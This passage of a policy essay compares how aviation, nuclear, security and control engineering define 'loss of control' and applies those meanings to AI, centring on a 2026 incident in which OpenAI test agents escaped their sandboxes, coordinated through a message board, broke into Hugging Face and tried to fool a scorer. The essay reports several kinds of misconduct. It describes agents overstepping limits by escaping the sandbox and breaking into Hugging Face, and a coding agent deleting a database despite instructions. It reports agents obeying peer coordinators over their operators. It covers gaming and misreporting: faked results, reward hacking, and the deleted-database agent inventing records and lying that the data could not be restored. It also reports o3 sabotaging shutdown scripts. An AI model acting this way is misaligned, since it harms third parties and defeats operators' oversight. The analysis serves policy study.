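| Aviation and space | A remote pilot cannot command a drone | An agent stops responding to instructions |
| Nuclear power | A chain reaction leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl | A system copies itself faster than anyone can delete the copies |
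| Nuclear power | An operator loses licensed radioactive material | A company does not know who has copies of its model |
| Cybersecurity | An outsider gets access to personal data | A hacker reads users' conversations with a chatbot |
| Cars | A car turns away from the path the driver intended | An agent overreacts to a small correction |
| Medicines | A chronic or latent infection spreads unchecked | Copies of a model lie unnoticed on many computers |

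"Loss of control" has several meanings even within the nuclear industry. A reactor engineer might take it to mean that a reactor needs to be shut down, while an inspector of radioactive materials might think of missing material that needs to be found.

Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings were too broad and too different from each other to be of much use for AI. They added that a future AI system might itself drive the loss of control, which other industries have not seriously had to deal with.

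The variety of meanings is the weaker objection, because nobody has to adopt all of them. AI policymakers could use only aviation's definition and speak of a model's significant, unintended departure from its instructions. The second objection is more convincing, because an official reading that definition would not learn that the model might hide the departure. The hostile state and the hacker in the table do act on purpose, but they attack the system from outside.

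Stix and colleagues read 130 works on AI risk, and most did not use the words "loss of control". They suspect the term is fairly new. The idea may therefore have come from AI researchers who called it something else, which makes it more plausible that older fields influenced the choice of words.

### A threshold from homeland security

Stix and colleagues then tried sorting AI scenarios by how bad they would be. They found 40 that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control from the AI field, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

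Stix and colleagues took their main dividing line from a 2011 assessment of national risks by the US Department of Homeland Security. It counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Stix and colleagues call anything smaller a "deviation". Above that threshold, loss of control is "bounded" if people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. It is "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction, whose cost they put at $550 trillion.

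A homeland security official can use this scale to compare an AI failure with a hurricane. But Stix and colleagues plot severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, and use the same dollar estimate for both, so their chart cannot show a severe failure that ends quickly or a mild one that persists. Even the cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so none of them is a deviation, the category that probably includes most AI failures so far.

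Their practical advice also comes from security. They recommend that an organisation consider where it uses an AI system, what the system can affect, and what it is permitted to do. For example, a ministry might let an agent draft letters but not send them. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and it limits the damage whether the agent is misaligned or just makes a mistake.

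### "An established engineering challenge"

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology were more enthusiastic about the older fields. They call loss of control an established engineering challenge because they see a common pattern in older accidents, in which a complex system that had been extensively tested did something its operators could not stop in time. They do not examine any particular accident in detail.

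Both groups could be right because they asked different questions. Stix and colleagues asked whether an older definition would work for AI, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether anything similar had happened before. The crash of Air France 447 is a precedent for operators who cannot keep up with a machine, but it does not help decide which chatbot failures to count as loss of control.

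The precedents are weaker evidence about misalignment, because the machines in them had no aims. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control of AI a hypothetical state and acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for it. Steven Kelly, one of the three, is a former FBI official who also served on the National Security Council staff. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), he called the risk "something unprecedented", because the technology could undermine human agency whichever country built it. He may think that only the stakes are new, not the type of failure, but an official who heard the risk compared with precedents and also called unprecedented could reasonably be confused.

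### The gap in policymakers' understanding

The report draws on four closed meetings that the institute held between April and October 2025, interviews with AI researchers and engineers, and two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response to an imaginary crisis. The people at the meetings came from AI companies, research organisations, universities and AI policy. They thought that researchers were absorbed in the details of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general awareness of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the exercises confirmed "a very real knowledge and perception gap".

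The strength of this evidence is hard to judge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis exercise the institute ran on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The exercise's title referred to AI risks and the future of conflict, so loss of control was probably only part of it. The February report does not say how many people took part in the exercises, how many of them were officials, or what they misunderstood. The people who first noticed the gap in understanding were also mostly the better informed, and experts in any subject tend to think that policymakers know too little about it.

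If the finding is right, it is evidence against the idea that the phrase was familiar enough to explain the risk. If it had been, officials who knew "loss of control" from aircraft or weapons should have had at least a rough idea of what it meant for AI. The phrase may still have sounded serious to them, even though they did not know what it involved.

Some officials may instead have had a clear but wrong idea of what "loss of control" meant, such as the Pentagon's older sense of a takeover by an enemy. The institute could have checked by asking everyone to define the term before the exercise began, but it does not report doing so.

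### Indications and warning

To close the gap, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues turned to indications and warning, a method Gladstone had also recommended. American intelligence analysts developed it in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. An indicator is an event that analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as an enemy fuelling its missiles. An indication is evidence that the event is happening, such as a photograph of fuel trucks beside the launch pads.

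The institute lists seven indicators for AI and eleven cases that it regards as indications. This table gives one case for each indicator that has any.

| Indicator | What to watch for | A reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | A system secretly pursues the wrong goal while appearing aligned | Models misbehaved covertly less often when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable people | Models learned to target the 2 per cent of users who were easy to manipulate |
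| Deception | It creates false beliefs | A coding agent invented more than 4,000 user records after deleting a database |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown or correction | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, tools or help it has no permission to use | None of the eleven |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues a goal that only matched the right one in training | The coin-collecting agent |
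| Model and behaviour drift | Its alignment gets worse over time | Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues claim that all seven have appeared in practice, but they assign none of their cases to unauthorised resource acquisition. Some of the cases might fit. For example, in a pre-release test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a website's "are you a robot?" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight.

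They then propose six warning levels, modelled on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases:

- Level 0: no indications anywhere.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in products that people are using, or several studies that point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different products or uses.
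- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, signs of deliberate concealment, and measurable harm.
- Level 5: control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and the harm is large.

Ritika Verma, another co-author of the report, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. This threshold resembles the boundary of the recoverable set in control theory.

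The database case shows that the levels might be hard to apply. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It made up records to replace the lost ones and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the originals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this sort of behaviour. On that reading, the case meets three of the four conditions for level 4: several indicators at once, concealment and harm. But it was isolated and people contained it quickly, which suggests level 2. It is unclear whether a case must meet every condition for a level, and the institute declines to say what level the world is at now.

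Verma called indications and warning "a familiar framework" for policymakers. Relying on this framework is probably better than relying on a familiar phrase, because the method gives officials something to do. It also assumes an adversary with intentions, so it suits a deceptive AI system better than the comparison with engineering accidents does.

But an army cannot easily hide thousands of troops, whereas a capable model might hide its misbehaviour, so a lack of indications would not be very reassuring. The institute adds that by level 4 an AI system may already be in wide use, and that it may act faster than people can respond to a warning.

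### Misaligned AI as an insider

In the June 2026 memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that agencies should treat the AI models they use much as they treat employees who could betray them, a risk security officials know well. Mark Beall, one of the four authors, also co-wrote the 2024 Gladstone report, which warned officials about "loss of control". The memo instead uses the terms "misaligned" and "insider risk".

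The American government defines insider risk as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The definition does not require malice. AI models increasingly have such access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the Pentagon runs them on classified networks, and more than 1.3 million people have used its GenAI.mil service. In experiments, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, all of which could cause such harm.

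One of the memo's human examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco. He used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. An AI agent that ran a network and locked out its operators would do much the same.

This makes "insider" a better term than "loss of control" for readers of the Pentagon's older documents, because an insider does not need to break in. Officials also know from cases such as that of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, that an insider can hide for decades.

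Most existing insider-risk rules do not cover AI because they define an insider as a person. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a web version of the memo, cites a 2017 defence law, a Pentagon instruction and the security manual for contractors as examples. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that would still prevent harm if it evaded the monitoring. They also want agencies to define in advance what behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

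The memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. American vetting guidelines cover debts and foreign contacts, and a model has neither. Copies of the same model could also work in a hundred offices and share the same flaw, whereas a human traitor works in only one. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misbehave in an experiment but not at work.

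The word "unwittingly" also makes the category very wide, because it covers mistakes that a human clerk could make. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that summarises notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst with a lower clearance. If the assistant mishandles the lines that nobody marked as secret, the paper counts this as both an insider threat and a loss-of-control threat.

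### Using the word "alignment"

In *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu described alignment for a national security audience as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. They did not borrow a term from another field.

They do use older military failures, but mostly as a contrast. In 1991 a software error in a Patriot battery's timing system caused it to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Engineers can find such errors in conventional software by following its rules step by step. They cannot do this with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. CNAS then gives three ways in which misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability:

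- Better capabilities can make it worse. A system that has learned to aim at the wrong targets will hit more of them as it improves.
- It can be invisible during development, as with the coin-collecting agent.
- Its errors are more likely to add up, because the system keeps working towards the wrong goal and may counteract attempts to correct it.

In one experiment, people watched through a camera and rewarded a robot arm when it seemed to grasp an object. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. A more skilful arm might have learned to fool the people watching more convincingly.

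The first of these differences raises doubts about one of the Institute for Security and Technology's cases. The Institute counts insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. If a more capable model would write safer code, the vulnerabilities are probably just due to a lack of skill.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, had already used the word "alignment", accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This suggests that senior officials noticed the problem without needing the phrase "loss of control", and that noticing it did not make them slow down. But they may have meant something milder by "alignment" than CNAS does, since the strategy does not define the word and the Pentagon's AI glossary describes it as a measure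 of whether models represent human preferences or values.

By mid-2026, officials in Washington could read about much the same risk under the names "loss of control", "insider risk" or "misalignment". None of these analysts reports an experiment testing whether the wording changes how officials react. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by giving officials the same two-page briefing under different, randomly chosen titles and asking whether they would assign staff to the problem.

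The experiment would need more people than a typical tabletop exercise. Suppose 40 per cent of officials would assign staff after reading about "misalignment" and 60 per cent after reading about "loss of control". Researchers would need about 97 officials in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

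In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism". They mean that both use the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop the methods and the limits on risk that gave it meaning.

One of Khlaaf and Myers West's examples is the safety case. In older industries, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a preset safety limit for a particular use in a particular setting. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company would instead use a safety case to set the target for a model's safeguards. They argue that this reverses the order, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target.

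They also think that developers should not set the limits. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, held that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the same as the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in developers' promises. The promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", for example, includes no number and no definition of a catastrophe.

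Engineers set limits on how often a device that must work in an emergency may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West list four standard safety levels. The lowest allows the device to fail up to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01 per cent. In the trials with o3, the shutdown script failed 79 per cent of the time, so it would not have met even the lowest standard. The experiment was artificial, and clearer instructions reduced sabotage by some models, but the comparison shows how much more reliable a developer might have to make a shutdown mechanism.

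Khlaaf and Myers West's main examples of borrowed terms are "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming", but their objection also applies to "loss of control". A former air force officer who hears the phrase might assume that AI has something like aviation's accident statistics, recovery training and certification of each aircraft design, and so might trust an AI system more than the evidence justifies. Khlaaf and Myers West also suggest that a borrowed word can lose its value. In their view, AI developers' use of "safety" for speculative dangers made it easier for Vice President JD Vance to dismiss "hand-wringing about safety", although safety methods keep power plants reliable.

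Khlaaf and Myers West regard much of the talk about what AI systems intend as speculation, and want developers to test systems for specific uses against fixed limits. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shutdown device fails less than 0.01 per cent of the time, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. AI developers could run that many, but the result would mean little if the model behaved differently in tests. This objection is the best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West, and it comes from CNAS's account of misalignment, although CNAS did not write it as a reply. There is evidence that some models do behave differently in tests. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts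 of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

Developers who talk about alignment are describing a type of failure that the older methods did not have to allow for and that could make ordinary safety tests misleading.

The reply does not address the missing limits on acceptable risk. Even if a model might behave better in tests than in use, somebody still has to decide how much risk from it is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national priority, but this is a reason to pay attention rather than an agreed limit. Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold defines how large a disaster must be to count as national, but not how often a country should tolerate one.

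## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 under each meaning of control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the second with one from the research group Redwood Research. The accounts give enough detail to apply each of the older meanings of control to the attack.

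### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

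Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for other ways. They discovered that a shared service that supplied their software could also carry messages between sandboxes, and they found weaknesses in it that let them reach the internet.

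OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted about 1,200 on the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Some 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

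| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for each other in the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through it, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to a message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The service fails, and OpenAI investigates, rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
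| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and starts to contain them |
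| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the experimental model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and copied four private collections of source code. According to SGGP's Vietnamese news report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets.

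### Outside the tested range

This was a loss of control by the aviation industry's definition, because the agents made a significant and unintended departure from the task OpenAI had set them. They had also left familiar conditions. OpenAI normally trains agents to cooperate through a tool it provides, and it says the message board took them outside the situations typical of their training. It had also given some of them far more time to reason than its customers' agents get, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

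The recovery owed little to OpenAI's skill. At about 01:30 Universal Time on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. OpenAI, the nearest equivalent of a flight crew, did not yet know that its agents were involved, so it could not learn much about how to recover from a similar attack.

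Like the stall warning on Air France 447, the alert of 27 June was correct, and people did not act on it. OpenAI's responders, however, understood more than the pilots did. They traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A state authority investigated that crash. METR's three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, on dates OpenAI had set and within a scope it had agreed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also admits that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. AI policymakers could usefully copy aviation's independent investigations, whatever they think of its definition of loss of control.

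The comparison with a flight envelope is less useful for understanding how the agents cooperated, because a flight envelope describes a single aircraft. When one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face's servers, it shared the method, and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours.

### Measurement, delay and remaining authority

A control engineer would see delay as OpenAI's main problem. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI's next alert came about eight days after the agents started, and it was about what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems.

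OpenAI has since set a much shorter limit. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the 13-hour break-in. The new default of pausing probably matters more than the speed, because on 27 June the staff had two weeks' warning and let the test continue.

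OpenAI still had plenty of authority when it did act. On 20 July its responders stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The system was therefore still in the recoverable set, from which some available action can restore safety. But it had left the safe set, because nobody could make the agents' copies of private code secret again.

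The margin may have been shrinking. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left behind. They used it to regain administrator access to the shared service, then took over a cluster of OpenAI's machines. Switching off the first group of agents had not returned the system to its original state, because the system's state included the files they had left on the servers.

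OpenAI's measurements were also vulnerable to tampering by the agents. METR found faked results in about 7 per cent of the agent records it examined, all apparently from small experiments by agents trying to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

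People could not have read all those logs in any case. At a Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI to monitor AI (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). METR had the same problem and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled it.

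Control theory can represent delay, false readings and a hostile disturbance, but the agents' division of labour would be hard to model. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tests so that others could learn from the results. An engineer who assumed each agent was only trying to pass its own test would not have predicted this.

### Five barriers

In nuclear terms, OpenAI failed at negative control, the assurance that nobody acts without a proper order. Several barriers should have prevented the attack.

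| Barrier | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Instructions to use only the assigned flaw | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and nearly always went ahead |
| Separation of the agents | The shared service let them leave messages |
| No internet access | Agents got out through weaknesses in the same service |
| Security monitoring | It worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue |
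| The safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products | OpenAI had switched them off for the test |

The second and third barriers both depended on one service, so they were much less independent than they looked. OpenAI had also given many test runs the same credential for that service, much as every Minuteman crew, by Blair's account, knew the unlock codes. Agents built the first message board without a break-in, using access that OpenAI had given them, so it is also a case of insider risk.

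The fifth barrier might have been the most effective. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

The agents sometimes acted as second keyholders for each other. One found that it could send email from a hacked computer and asked on the message board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But this was unusual, and more than 90 per cent of the agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began joined in. In about 1,300 records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

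OpenAI later tested a different second keyholder, a model that reviews risky actions before an agent can take them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It had not spent days exchanging messages with the agents, and perhaps that independence matters as much as a different design.

The nuclear comparison focuses on locks and who holds the keys. It helps less with an attack that agents built from hundreds of small steps, many of them ordinary uses of software.

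### Orders from other agents

Like MacArthur in Korea, the agents understood their orders and went beyond them. OpenAI had instructed each agent to use only the assigned flaw and had told it that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it."

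The agents also gave each other orders. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. METR picked 30 agents at random and traced work by 9 of them back to this agent. The agents adopted commands such as HOLD and VETO. Some recruited others, which had little time left, for experiments that would probably end the recruits' runs. One recruit reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

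An army would call this a rival chain of command and a serious mutiny. The coordinators had only the authority that other agents gave them. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but METR did not investigate whether it did.

The human chain of command also had a gap. The on-call staff knew about the message board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or how significant it was. Those leaders had the authority to stop the test but did not know they needed to. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause a test, who can isolate a system and who must approve a restart.

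Orders alone do not explain why the agents wanted to attack Hugging Face. METR sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Only 25 of the 100 referred to an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all were interested in the test's scorer.

### A judge that did not exist

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's August report largely gives the same account, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. METR roughly classified 100 agents and found that this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the classification closely, and it acknowledges that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

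The agents had already worked out, within hours, how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to deceive this scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

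This motive seems to have come from training. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the experimental model and found that agents had earned rewards by cheating. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but gained access to the original and copied it. Such cheating became more common as training went on. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is closely related to goal misspecification, because OpenAI rewarded a score that agents could raise without using the skill it wanted them to learn.

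None of the older fields would have prepared an investigator to look for a model's tendency to cheat when a task was impossible. A safety engineer could repair all five barriers without changing that tendency.

### What officials and analysts called the attack

The attack counts as a loss of control under the EU Code's definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It does not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days and at a cost it could easily bear. It would qualify under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on several grounds, including that the agents broke their operators' rules and acted beyond their intended scope.

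OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the language of alignment, describing the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Other accounts put more emphasis on people. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to the warning signs that OpenAI missed. Branch's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) calls the incident "a foreseeable governance failure" that resulted from OpenAI's own decisions.

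Members of Congress favoured the word "rogue". Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a letter with 16 questions on 9 September and accused the company of being "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Blumenthal sent a separate letter. Hawley's subcommittee, which oversees disaster management, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September, where he drew a comparison with faulty products, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Altman declined to attend, according to Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

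Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the attack when they introduced a bill that would require developers to build "kill switches" into their models. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* also reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thought the attack showed the urgency of the government's own AI testing centre. The reporter uses the phrase "loss of control" in that passage, outside the quotation from Obernolte.

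Lawyers applied existing law to the attack. The day before the Senate hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, treating the attack as a hack. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued the company. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes him describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had worked hard to address "misaligned model activity" and that every major AI laboratory had the same problem.

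Bonta may have come closer than the senators to using the policy phrase "loss of control". *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Bonta said OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents in at least 80 cases. SGGP, relaying NBC News, also refers to loss of control and adds that OpenAI had made only 27 of the cases public. Both reports are translations, so the English complaint may use other words. The legal claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition.

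These names lead to different remedies. If the attack was a hack, a court can order OpenAI to keep its agents out of other people's computers. If the agents were a faulty product, OpenAI pays for the damage. Either remedy could give the company a good reason to improve its models' alignment, but a judge could decide either case without asking what the agents were trying to do.

### "Internal controls"

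The White House accord of September 2026 introduced another meaning of "control". It asks AI companies for "internal controls", a term from corporate audit for procedures by which a company checks its own work, such as having one employee approve a payment that another requested. These procedures control the company's staff and records rather than a machine.

An auditor could have asked why so many test runs shared a credential, or who had the authority to let a test continue after a security alert. But a company could answer every such question well and still train a model that cheats. Auditors also know that separating duties between two employees fails if they collude, and about 1,200 agents did something very similar.

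The accord is voluntary. According to Krishnan, Blumenthal pointed out at the Senate hearing that companies that are only "morally bound" could decide to stop being bound.

In the same month, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. The word "incident" suits two governments that distrust each other because it covers a hack, a malfunction and a misaligned model without assigning blame. Because the term is so broad, each side can also decide for itself which events are worth reporting.

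### Attention before and after the attack

The attack got officials' attention and appears to have persuaded them more than the phrase "loss of control" did. The kill-switch bill and the California lawsuit both refer to the attack directly, and neither depended on a particular name for the risk. By comparison, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had contained the words "loss-of-control scenario" since September 2025 and was still in committee the following June.

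Their interest predated the attack. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers to let the government review advanced models before release. British agencies had been contributing to AI assessments since 2023. Hawley had been working on the subject for at least ten months, and might otherwise have treated the attack as an ordinary data breach.

The attack's effect is also hard to separate from other causes. Hawley wrote his letter seven weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure but two weeks after the detailed reports, which suggests that the details mattered. In the meantime, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breaches by their own agents. Two researchers' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity had also spread widely that week, and Hawley used such warnings to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

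OpenAI's agents had been passing notes since May, but Congress didn't react because nobody outside the company knew. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

The attention has so far led to more inquiries than rules. September's hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing on AI risks. Her reason, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, is that "a bad actor" will use AI to carry out a major attack. Her warning is about misuse, but no bad actor was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
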